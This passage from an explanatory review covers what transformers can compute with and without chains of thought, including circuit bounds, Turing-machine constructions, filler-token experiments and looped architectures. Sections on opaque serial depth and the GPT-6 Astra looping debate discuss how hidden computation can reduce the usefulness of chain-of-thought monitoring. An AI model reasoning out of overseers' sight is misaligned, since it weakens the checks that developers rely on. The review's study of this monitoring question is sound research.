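| Proportional to log n | Nothing outside L, and nothing outside TC0 if the vocabulary is fixed | Log precision; for TC0, numbers without an exponent |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than n² time or more memory than about n | Log precision; for the regular languages, also averaging hard attention and projected pre-norm |
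| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | The same, and strict causal masking |

The constructions that show what transformers can do rely on three small departures from the models in use. Averaging hard attention gives equal weight to all the highest-scoring positions and none to the rest. Projected pre-norm lets a layer normalize a chosen part of its input instead of the whole vector. Strict causal masking lets a position read only the positions before it, not itself. The upper bounds hold with or without these conditions.

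The biggest difference is between logarithmic and linear chains. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help. A linear number is enough for the five cups, and about n² tokens are enough to decide whether a route connects two towns on a map of one-way roads. A logarithmic number is too few for the road problem unless that problem lies in L, and most theorists doubt that it does.

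Even for polynomially long chains, the proof of a benefit at log precision assumes that TC0 differs from P, which nobody has proved. At constant precision, the benefit is proved without that assumption. A single pass stays in AC0 and so cannot compute parity, but a chain can do so by recording after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

### One token per gate

Li, Liu and colleagues prove that if a family of circuits solves a problem with T(n) gates on inputs of length n, then a transformer with a fixed number of layers and constant precision can solve it by generating about T(n) tokens. The model's vectors need a length proportional to log n, so that every position has its own code.

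Each token in the chain is the output of one gate. The positional encoding at each position contains the type of the next gate and the indices of its inputs. Attention fetches the values of those inputs, the feed-forward network applies AND, OR or NOT, and the model writes the result. For example, in a circuit with inputs x₁ and x₂, gate 3 computes NOT x₁ and gate 4 computes x₂ AND gate 3. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4, which is the answer. The depth of the circuit makes no difference, because the model computes one gate at a time.

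The position codes contain the circuit's wiring diagram, so each input length may need a different model. This assumption is generous because a family of circuits with arbitrary wiring can solve some problems that no computer program can. If a problem's answer depends only on the length of the input, the circuit for each length can have the right answer built in. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses the same weights for all lengths, so it does not allow this.

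If the vectors may be much longer, growing as a fixed power of n, each token can add more computing power than a single gate. Li, Liu and colleagues show that, with log precision, transformers that generate T tokens before the answer can then solve exactly the problems that circuits of about T + 1 components can, where each component can perform a whole TC0 computation.

They also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks, with vectors of length 512, eight attention heads and various numbers of layers.

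| Task | Input | What the chain records | Believed to be serial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Numbers from 0 to 6 | The sum so far, modulo 7 | No |
| Permutation composition | Rearrangements of five objects | The combined rearrangement so far | Yes |
| Iterated squaring | A number r and a prime p, both below 1,000 | r², r⁴, r⁸ and so on, modulo p | Yes |
| Circuit evaluation | A list of gates | The type, input values and output of each gate | Yes |

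Each model trained for a million steps, on 64 new examples per step. A chain gives a model more information to learn from as well as more passes, so in a control condition, called "hint", the models learned to predict the same intermediate results at earlier positions but could not read them back as input. On permutation composition, accuracy without a chain mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. With a chain, the models did well. On all three serial tasks, models did better with the chain than with the hint, especially when they had few layers, and a single layer with a chain was enough for iterated squaring. On modular addition, shallow models with hints did well at moderate lengths, and the chain mainly helped with long inputs.

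The control makes it unlikely that the chain helped only by providing more labels. But the researchers trained and tested the models at the same lengths and designed the chains by hand. The failures without a chain agree with the theory, but failures of trained models cannot establish an architectural limit.

### Imitating a Turing machine

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. It has a fixed set of internal states and an endless tape of cells, each containing one symbol. At each step, a head reads the symbol in one cell. A fixed table then gives the machine's next state, the symbol to write in the cell and the direction to move the head. A system is Turing-complete if it can imitate any Turing machine, and therefore any computer program.

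Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete if they can generate unlimited tokens. Their transformer had separate parts for reading the input and writing the output, a nonstandard form of attention and no layer normalization. Its position codes contained i, 1/i and 1/i² for position i, so the codes grew without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs none of these features and works even without position codes. It simulates each step of a Turing machine with one token.

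The model has no tape. Each token instead records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction of its move, and the model works out the contents of the tape from these records. To generate the next token, it goes through four stages:

1. It adds up all the moves so far to find the head's current cell.
2. It finds the last time the head was at that cell, using the layer-norm hash and a small bonus for later positions.
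3. It reads which symbol the machine wrote there, or takes the original symbol if the machine has never written there.
4. It looks up the machine's next action in the table.

For instance, if the moves so far are right, right, left and right, the head is two cells to the right of where it started. It was last there after the second move, so the third token shows what the machine wrote in that cell before moving left.

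The proof uses hard attention, which real models don't have. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention. Its transformer imitates a different machine, which has only a few counters and can add fixed amounts to them, subtract fixed amounts and test whether a counter is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines are as powerful as Turing machines, and they suit softmax attention because it is good at counting. Each token in the chain names one action of the machine, and the model calculates a counter's value from how many times each action appears in the text.

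For example, the machine can check whether a string contains an even number of a's by starting a counter at the number of a's, subtracting 2 as long as the counter is positive, and accepting if it reaches zero. With four a's, the chain is "subtract, subtract, accept". With three, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the machine rejects.

Counts alone carry too little information about the order of the symbols. Jiang and colleagues prove that, without position codes, their counting method cannot recognize palindromes, which read the same in both directions. So they add a relative position code, a term in the attention score that depends on the positions of the two tokens. The same code works for all Turing machines. It lets the model convert the input into numbers for the counters by writing dummy tokens until the length of the text, in binary, encodes the input. For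 an input of 50 symbols, this takes more than 2⁵¹ tokens, or about two quadrillion.

They also trained transformers on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognizing prime numbers, with strings of up to 100 symbols. With binary numbers and the position code, accuracy was 100% on strings of 101 to 300 symbols. Without the code, it was between 64% and 95% at the lengths used in training and at most 0.4% on longer strings. These models used chains far shorter than the general proof requires, because each task had its own counter machine.

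*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) avoids both the huge chains and the high precision by letting the model grow slightly. Its transformers store each position number as a vector with one binary digit per entry, so that every entry is −1, 0 or 1. Different positions then get clearly different attention scores, and rounding does little harm. The table shows how each construction's requirements grow with t, the number of steps the Turing machine runs.

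| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Tokens | Size of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | log t | t | Fixed |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Softmax | Constant | t·log t | Fixed depth, width log t, and more than t stored numbers |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | t | Exponential in t | Fixed |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | log log t | t | Depth and width log t |

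Kolaitis and Sengupta measure precision against the length of the text, so they list Jiang and colleagues' result as needing only log precision. This is consistent with the result, because the length is exponential in t and its logarithm is therefore proportional to t.

No construction in the table combines softmax attention, a fixed model, low precision and short chains. "Transformers are Turing-complete" is therefore true of several idealized kinds of transformer, each of which differs from deployed models.

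### How many tokens a task needs

Longer chains take more time and computation. Each token requires a full forward pass, and the passes must run one after another. Each pass also attends to a longer text than the one before, so the total computation for attention grows with the square of the length.

Merrill and Sabharwal's time bound also implies a minimum chain length. If every algorithm for some problem needs about n⁴ steps, then t(n)² must be at least about n⁴. No matter how capable the model is, the chain therefore needs at least about n² tokens, up to logarithmic factors.

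In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) began a systematic study of the minimum number of chain-of-thought tokens that particular algorithmic problems require. Their bounds for hard-attention transformers are tight up to logarithmic factors. They were responding to experiments in which transformers seemed to need chains even for problems in TC0, such as parity and multiplication, where the circuit bounds would allow an immediate answer. The new bounds do not automatically apply to softmax attention, because Chiang and Cholak constructed a softmax transformer that computes parity without any chain.

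Mirtaheri and colleagues derive a bound on the number of reasoning steps from an abstract model of reasoning about networks, in which each step reveals the neighbours of one point. The network is two separate paths of L connections each, with randomly named points. The task is to decide which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. L − 1 steps are always enough, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer the success rate is exactly 50%, because the names don't indicate which path a point belongs to. The result applies to transformers only if each token explores no more than one point, which is plausible for a model with few layers, but nobody has proved it.

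In theory, the five-cup problem can be solved with fewer than one token per swap. If the model's width can grow as a power of n, the number of swaps, each pass can process a block of log₂ n swaps by looking up the result in a table. Five cups allow ten possible swaps, so the table needs 10^(log₂ n) rows, or about n^3.3, which is a fixed power of n. A list of 1,024 swaps would then take 103 tokens instead of 1,024, but the table would have ten billion rows. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the number of tokens must still grow faster than any multiple of log n.

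A normal computer can read any memory address in one step, but a Turing machine has to move its head along the tape to reach a distant cell. Imitating t steps of a normal computer on a Turing machine can therefore take about t² steps, and about as many tokens in the chain of thought. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this overhead. In its construction, the chain records each write to memory as an entry with an address and a value. To read an address, the model searches for the latest entry with that address.

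The log takes about log(n + t) tokens per step if the program does not multiply or divide, and up to the square of that if it does. Programs without multiplication or division could not do better with ordinary tokens, because writing down a w-bit number takes tokens in proportion to w. Sorting a million items takes about 20 million steps on a normal computer. Ignoring constant factors, it would take about half a billion tokens with the new method and 400 trillion with one that goes through a Turing machine.

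The construction with ordinary tokens uses hard attention and vectors whose length grows with the square of log n. For transformers of fixed width, Li, Svete and colleagues need either to let the model pass on whole vectors instead of tokens or to add a recurrent layer, which carries a running state along the text. They leave open whether a plain transformer of fixed width can imitate ordinary programs this efficiently.

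### Finite windows and fixed precision

All the universality proofs assume that the model can read its whole chain, however long it gets. Real models can read only a limited length of text at once, called the context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of a 256,000-token window, which holds about half a megabyte at 17 bits per token.

A transformer with a fixed window, fixed precision and a fixed rule for choosing the next token can have only a finite number of possible texts in its window. If old tokens drop out as new ones arrive, the window must eventually contain exactly the same text again, and from then on the output repeats forever. Such a model is a finite-state machine and not Turing-complete. A laptop with fixed memory is also a finite-state machine, so this alone does not make transformers weaker than other computers. However, a laptop can be given a larger disk without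 changing its processor, while a transformer with a longer window may also need more precise numbers, different position codes or more layers.

Rounding can cause problems at short context lengths. Many models use the 16-bit number format bfloat16, in which the next number after 256 is 258. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that Llama 2, which uses this format and reads up to 4,096 tokens, therefore cannot give exactly equal weight to 257 positions. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, rounding can break the log-precision constructions at small context lengths even with 32-bit numbers. Their own construction works with bfloat16 up to about 10³⁸ tokens. So fixed precision rules out some methods, but a model of modest size can still imitate a Turing machine for any number of steps that could matter in practice.

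The context window is a tighter constraint, but models can loosen it by writing summaries. Brösamle and Eckstein also study models that regularly summarize their current state, discard the rest of the text and continue from the summary. The window then only has to hold the memory the Turing machine uses, not its whole history. They tested this by training small transformers to solve Sudokus with a standard search procedure. A 12-layer model that wrote summaries was trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which take between one and nine million tokens each.

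Without summaries, a six-layer model did badly on long chains even though its training included chains of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. At least in this experiment, the bottleneck was the model's size rather than its precision. Summaries work well for Sudoku because the state of the search stays small however long the search takes. A task that needs more working memory than the context window can hold would need outside storage.

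### Limits that every computer has

A Turing-complete system still cannot solve every problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This problem, called the halting problem, is undecidable, which means that any proposed method gives a wrong answer or no answer in some cases. A transformer with an unlimited chain cannot solve it either, because an ordinary program can imitate the transformer token by token.

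The halting problem also applies to the transformers themselves. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, a Turing-complete transformer cannot have a chain length fixed in advance, and has to stop when it writes a special token. Since such transformers can simulate any program, no general method can predict whether a given one will ever write that token. If the chain length t(n) is fixed and computable, one can find out by running the model for t(n) steps.

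Time limits work in the same way. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding which side can force a win in chess on an n × n board takes exponential time. So no transformer can do this for every board size with a polynomial number of tokens, and no other program can do it in polynomial time either. The five-cup limit, by contrast, comes from the architecture, if the conjecture behind it is true. A few lines of code can follow the cups through a list of swaps of any length, reading it once, and a transformer can also follow them if it writes down the order after each swap.

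## Whether the written steps do the work

A chain of thought could help a model because its content carries intermediate results from one forward pass to the next, as in the five-cup construction. It could also help because the extra tokens, whatever their content, give the model more positions to compute on. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by replacing a finished chain with meaningless text of the same length and then asking the model for the answer.

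### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues proved what any transformer can achieve after such a replacement. They call a circuit shallow if it belongs to a TC0 family, and define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit reaches on randomly drawn inputs. The definition fixes in advance the circuit's depth and how fast its size can grow with input length, because otherwise a large enough circuit could store the answer to every input of a given length, and the ceiling would always be 100%.

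The ceiling for parity is 100%. For the five cups, suppose each step is chosen at random from the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. There are then 60 possible final orders. Under the hardness assumption of He and colleagues, the ceiling on long lists is almost exactly 1/60, so a shallow circuit can do almost no better than guessing.

The three theorems below hold for every transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision, however it is trained. Under the Necessity theorem, a model's accuracy is at most the ceiling if its chain is replaced with text that does not depend on the chain's content, such as filler, random tokens or a second copy of the question. This is because producing the replacement and running one more forward pass takes a constant number of shallow stages, which together are still shallow.

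The Depth theorem relates the model's accuracy to how its chain is generated. If a shallow procedure could write chains with nearly the same distribution as the model's, so that the probability of any set of chains differs by at most 0.1, the model's accuracy could exceed the ceiling by at most 0.1. A chain that raises accuracy far above the ceiling must therefore contain tokens that build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input. For the same reason, no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task into a fixed number of tokens.

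According to the Locality theorem, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain as accurately as the model does, because the model produces the answer in one pass. All the serial work happens while the model writes the chain. None of the theorems requires the chain to be understandable to a person or to give the true reasons for the answer.

### Small models with and without a chain

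He and colleagues tested the theorems on four-layer transformers trained from scratch on lists of 8 to 128 even permutations. With a chain that recorded the result after every step, the models were right every time at every length. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the chain, accuracy fell to 1.5% to 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also needed their chains, scoring 71% to 80% on 32-step lists with them and at most 1.9% without them.

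Other models had to answer without a chain, although their training data included the correct result at every position. They could follow a list for about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of steps, which was always well above one per layer.

Two of the experiments produced failures that an architectural limit cannot easily explain. One used a different task with 60 possible results, which combines even rearrangements of four objects with counting in fives. A shallow circuit can solve this task at every length, so the accuracy ceiling is 100%. Models without a chain scored only 25% on lists of 128 steps, because they computed the part of the answer that counting can give and guessed the rest. In the other experiment, models were trained to write only every second result, or every third, and so on, and they never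 did better than chance. But a four-layer model can combine about 30 rearrangements in one pass, so weights that combine two or three at a time very probably exist, and training did not produce them.

### Erasing the chains of large models

He and colleagues then gave the problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. An object starts in one of 60 orientations, the prompt lists several rotations and explains what each one does, and the model must name the final orientation. With its full chain, the largest model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler or no chain, no model scored above 3% at any length.

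This agrees with the Necessity theorem, but the theorem does not explain a failure on four rotations, because a small two-layer transformer can easily compute those in one pass. The Qwen3 models also scored at most 3% without a chain on a task equivalent to adding numbers on a 60-hour clock, where the ceiling is 100%. They had not learned to do either task in one pass.

The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models on competition mathematics. The smaller models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the chain with filler and forcing an immediate answer lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set by 52 to 60 percentage points. On AIME, a harder exam, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points for the 2024 problems and 69 for the 2025 problems. Without their chains, the models solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the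 largest model solved the most. However, the share of problems that needed the chain was about the same for every model size.

Cutting the chain short showed when the answer becomes available. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, accuracy stayed close to the share of problems for which the remaining part of the chain already contained the answer:

| Part of the chain kept | Correct answers | Answer already in that part |
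|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13% | 16% |
| First 50% | 33% | 38% |
| First 75% | 60% | 68% |

Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The model only has to find the sentence that states the answer, which one pass can do. The order of the steps may still have mattered while the model was writing them. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He and colleagues argue that restoring the order would require serial computation that a single pass cannot do. A simpler explanation is that the shuffle destroys the information about which number is the answer.

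The losses of 52 to 82 points show that these models depend on the content of their chains, which filler of the same length can't replace. They don't show that a transformer with different weights would also need a chain, because these models were trained to answer after one, and nobody knows the highest score a transformer could reach on MATH-500 or AIME without written steps.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

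Tokens without content help in some experiments. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to write a row of dots before the answer. With the dots, the models solved two tasks that they could not solve when they answered immediately. One was a version of the 3SUM problem. Each possible triple of numbers can be checked independently, so a model can use the extra positions to check many triples in parallel. The models learned to use the dots only with specially designed training data.

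Sachin Goyal and colleagues tested a related idea in *Think Before You Speak* (2024), using a pause token that delays the answer. A model with a billion parameters improved on eight of nine tasks when it was trained with pauses from the beginning. The gain was 18 points on a reading test but only one point on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

Newer models benefit from filler without any special training. In measurements from December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 45% of about 900 fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. Dots, lorem ipsum text and stating the problem five times worked about as well. Changing the prompt's explanation of the filler made almost no difference, so the gain does not seem to come from encouragement. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of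 filler, but very large amounts often lowered it. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, was the first model to gain measurably from repetition.

These gains do not contradict the TC0 bound, because filler makes the corresponding circuit wider but not deeper as long as its length is at most a fixed power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that, with enough filler, idealized transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve all the problems in TC0 and no others.

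The content of filler is also fixed in advance, so nothing that the model computes in its top layer returns to the bottom layer. But filler lets the model do more work in parallel. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, it could compute the four products of single digits at different positions and add them in a later layer. Repeating a problem also lets the model process the beginning of the problem using the question at the end. It can't do this in the first copy, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, but every position in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy.

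Opus 4.5 has the same number of layers with and without filler, so the problems it solved only with filler did not require more layers than it has. Its failure to answer them immediately could easily be mistaken for a limit of depth.

### Where chains help and where they do not

If chains of thought help mainly by adding sequential steps, they should help most on problems with many steps that depend on one another. Kurtulush tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) with three models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered the same questions both directly and with a chain of up to 2,048 tokens.

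| Benchmark | Questions | Change with a chain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | +54 to +68 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | +55 to +68 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 0 to +3 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | –29 (7B), +9 (8B), +23 (32B) |

Within a benchmark, the benefit also grew with the number of steps in the problem. On GSM8K, the largest model's direct answers were correct on 54% of problems with up to three steps, 18% with four to six, and 7% with seven or more, though the last group had only 14 problems. With a chain of thought, accuracy stayed above 91% in every group. The chain still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 points when the names and numbers in the problems were changed, so memorized answers do not explain the difference.

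Kurtulush registered the hypotheses before most of the data came in. One predicted that chains would hurt performance on knowledge questions by adding noise, but their effect on MMLU and ARC-Challenge was close to zero or slightly positive. This null result is also weak evidence about depth, because the models may have seen these questions in training and already scored up to 95% without a chain. Kurtulush also corrects scoring errors in an earlier version of the paper, which greatly overstated the 32B model's gain on HumanEval.

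The 7B model still lost 29 points on HumanEval after the corrections, and Kurtulush does not explain why. The direct condition on HumanEval allowed 256 tokens, so the comparison was between writing code immediately and explaining it first. The breakdown of HumanEval by depth is unreliable, since the 32B model's direct scores average about 16% across the depth groups but its overall score is 62%.

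The study's theoretical labels are loose. It classes GSM8K as P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in P, even though GSM8K problems have only two to eight steps, and it classes MMLU as TC0. When an independent model classified the kind of computation each question needs, its agreement with the labels was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The target was 0.7. The study's hypotheses came from the bound of Chen and colleagues, which Kurtulush acknowledges does not apply at realistic prompt lengths. A 64-layer model that fails on seven dependent steps has probably not reached the limit of its architecture.

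The chains also gave the models much more total computation, and the study cannot separate the effect of this from the benefit of writing down intermediate results. In the filler experiments of He and colleagues, accuracy on similar mathematics problems fell when filler of the same length replaced the chain. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the chain's benefit in multi-step mathematics comes mostly from its content.

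### Depth without written tokens

Models can also get more sequential steps without writing anything. A looped transformer applies the same layers several times before it emits a token, so running a block of 20 layers four times gives 80 steps. The vectors from the end of one loop go straight into the next, and they carry far more information than a token, which holds about 17 bits.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model that can repeat a block of layers any number of times at inference. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and eight distinct layers. Four of these form the repeated block and the other four run once, so 32 loops produce a depth of 132 layers.

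Looping suits the method of merging neighbouring swaps because every round of merging is the same operation. A block that performs one round could process 1,024 swaps in ten loops, whereas a chain of thought that records the order after every swap takes 1,024 tokens. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved more generally that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can recognize all regular languages and decide whether a route connects two points in a network. This holds even for highly uniform transformers, whose layers largely repeat.

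The number of loops must grow with the input for this to work. A model that always stops after 64 loops, for example, is equivalent to a deeper transformer with a fixed number of layers, so its forward pass is still in TC0. He and colleagues show that the same applies to any constant number of hidden steps, however much information each one passes on.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) attributes the remaining problem to where information sits in the network. If a model reads that someone took a fishing pole to the bank, it may work out only in its sixth layer that "bank" means a riverbank. The first five layers at later words cannot use this result. Each further update to the situation moves the model's current state to a higher layer, until no layers are left. Looping adds layers at the top, but it does not return the state to the bottom for the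 next word.

A fully recurrent model sends information from high layers at one position to low layers at the next, so it can track a state indefinitely. But it trains more slowly, because it has to process the positions of a training text in order, whereas an ordinary transformer processes them all at once.

Opaque serial depth puts these designs on one scale. In the version by Sheffield and colleagues, which Redwood Research published, a step is an operation on two 32-bit numbers. A standard transformer has a depth of roughly

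layers × (4·log₂(vector length) + log₂(text length) + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. With 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the text with filler adds only 80.

| Design | What passes between steps without becoming text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, with or without a chain | Nothing | One forward pass |
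| Whole transformer looped k times per token | Vectors at the same position | k times as much |
| Mamba and DeltaNet, which carry a running state | The state | Moderately higher, because a parallel method can compute the same result |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds back vectors instead of tokens | One vector per step | One pass times the number of steps |

This measure counts the computation steps that could happen between readable tokens. It doesn't measure how well a model uses them. No chain-of-thought model with downloadable weights exceeds 17,000. A latent reasoning model that takes a thousand latent steps would have a thousand times the depth of its single pass.

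### Looping in GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public issue in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before the release, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (The Information) reported that a new technique had improved the model but would also make less of its reasoning visible. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) identified the technique as looping in part of the model. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

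*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that OpenAI would share more details later. These statements do not include the number of loops, which layers repeat or the depth of GPT-4. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) calls the claims about the architecture rumours.

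The issue attracted attention because AI companies read chains of thought to check what their models are doing. Redwood Research notes that Astra's chains are substantially less useful for this than those of earlier OpenAI models. It says greater depth may contribute, but that the cause is unclear. Raschka points out that reusing layers does not in itself suppress a visible chain. Reusing layers may let a model write fewer tokens, but making the model larger may too.

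On one informal benchmark, Astra also follows long calculations about three times as far as other OpenAI models without writing any reasoning tokens. Better weights could have the same effect at the same depth, so this does not prove looping.

If Astra uses a fixed maximum number of loops, the TC0 bound still applies. The bound would fail only if the number of sequential steps could grow with the input. Doubling the depth could still matter a great deal in practice. In the five-cup problem, it doubles the possible rounds of merging, so if 80 layers were enough for a million swaps, 160 would be enough for a trillion.

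This could happen even with few loops per token. One memory-saving option in Geiping and colleagues' design shares stored keys and values across loops, so an early loop at one position can read the result of a late loop at a previous position. Hidden depth can then grow with the length of the text, and even filler tokens would add sequential steps. Pachocki's figure would rule this out in Astra if the figure covers a whole answer, but not if it covers only the computation for one token.

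Whether the single-pass bound applies to a particular commercial model therefore depends on details that its developer may not have published.

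## What training finds and what weights can express

The proofs that a chain of thought lets transformers solve problems outside TC0 use weights chosen by hand, whereas training has to find such weights from a random starting point.

Most training uses gradient descent. Each step measures the model's error on some examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect that error (the gradient), and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure can miss suitable weights in several ways. The gradient may carry almost no information about where they are, or they may be so isolated that even a tiny change makes them unsuitable. Many settings of the weights may also fit the training examples equally well but give different outputs on longer inputs.

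### Parity is easy to express and hard to learn

Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights that compute parity in one forward pass, but found that training did not reach such a solution. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this with a quantity called average sensitivity. This is the number of positions in a string of n bits at which flipping the bit changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. The average sensitivity is 1 for "what is the first bit?" and grows like √n for "are most of the bits 1?". For parity it is n, the maximum, because every flip changes the answer.

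Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer with high average sensitivity must be fragile. Suppose the two possible answers are +1 and −1, and someone shifts the weights by a small distance in a random direction. On sufficiently long inputs, the average squared change in the output is then at least about

average sensitivity / n,

minus a term that is tiny for wide models. This holds however small the shift is. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is the change one would see if the output fell to 0, halfway between the two answers. The cause is layer normalization, which has to magnify the tiny effect of a single bit. A slight error in the weights upsets the magnification.

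Training can still succeed on short strings. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random shifts in the weights changed the output. For parity, the change grew steadily with string length. For three less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. Weights that are only approximately right for parity must fail once the strings are long enough, which explains why models that learn parity on short strings do badly on longer ones.

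A chain of thought removes the difficulty. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, each new token depends only on the previous token and one input bit, so its sensitivity stays bounded. In the experiments, fragility remained low even for strings of about 300 bits.

Circuit classes cannot explain this benefit, because parity is in TC0. Amiri and colleagues point out that the sensitivity of multiplication and finding a median, which are also in TC0, grows in the same way. However, the theorem covers only encoders, not the decoders behind current language models, and it describes the region around good weights rather than the path that training takes.

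### When the final answer carries no signal

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies a different parity problem. The answer is the parity of k of the d input bits, and the model has to learn from examples which k bits count. If 32 of 64 bits count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess with 31 of the 32 bits right scores no better than a random one. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct.

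Earlier work had proved that a method using polynomially many gradients cannot beat guessing on this problem if the gradients contain a tiny amount of badly placed noise. Kim and Suzuki extended a weaker form of this result to finite training sets. The limit applies to any model, transformer or not, that learns this way from final answers. Other methods can avoid it. For example, a standard method for solving linear equations finds the subset from roughly d examples.

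Supervised intermediate steps make the problem easy. Kim and Suzuki arrange the relevant bits in a tree where each step is the parity of two earlier values, so 32 bits take 31 steps. During training, the model receives the correct earlier steps instead of its own attempts (teacher forcing). Each step then has at most a few thousand candidate pairs, and the right pair stands out because its parity always matches the target. A one-layer transformer learns all the steps in a single gradient update, given somewhat more than d² examples.

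If the model has to build on its own steps during training, it needs log₂ k updates and a filter that blocks any step whose inputs the model has not yet learned to compute. In experiments with 100,000 strings of 64 bits, a model trained only on final answers did no better than chance, and extra layers did not help. Supervising the steps without teacher forcing or the filter lowered the error on individual steps, but the final answers were still no better than chance. Adding either teacher forcing or the filter to the step supervision allowed the model to solve the task.

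The proof is for a simplified transformer. Its feed-forward part is fixed in advance to compute the parity of two bits, and its attention learns only which positions to read. For ordinary parity, where all the bits count, *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing trains a one-layer transformer to solve the problem with a chain of thought.

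### A learner that sees only short chains

A model that has learned to follow cups through 30 swaps may fail at 60. Success on inputs or chains longer than any in training is called length generalization. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved that, under an idealized model of learning and with a fixed set of tokens, step-by-step generation does not let transformers solve problems outside TC0 if length generalization is also required.

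*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) defines the idealized learner. For each length n, the learner receives every correct text of up to n tokens, including input and chain. It selects a transformer that predicts every next token in these texts correctly, favoring simpler transformers. The candidates have finite precision, and position can directly affect their attention only through the distance between two tokens, and only up to some maximum distance. A task counts as learnable with length generalization if, once n is large enough, the selected transformer is also correct on texts up to a longer test length f(n).

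C-RASP is a small programming language for describing tasks on which this learner succeeds. At each position in the text, a C-RASP program can:

- check which token is there, or a fixed distance earlier
- count the earlier positions that meet some condition
- add, subtract and compare such counts
- combine conditions with AND, OR and NOT

The version that Kraus and colleagues use can also check regular patterns in the position number, such as whether it is odd. But no version can look up swap number j when j changes as the chain grows.

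A chain can compute parity using only these operations. Without looking up any individual bit, the program writes E for even, then alternates between O for odd and E until the chain has one more token than the input has 1s. For the input 1101, it writes E O E O, and the last token gives the answer, odd.

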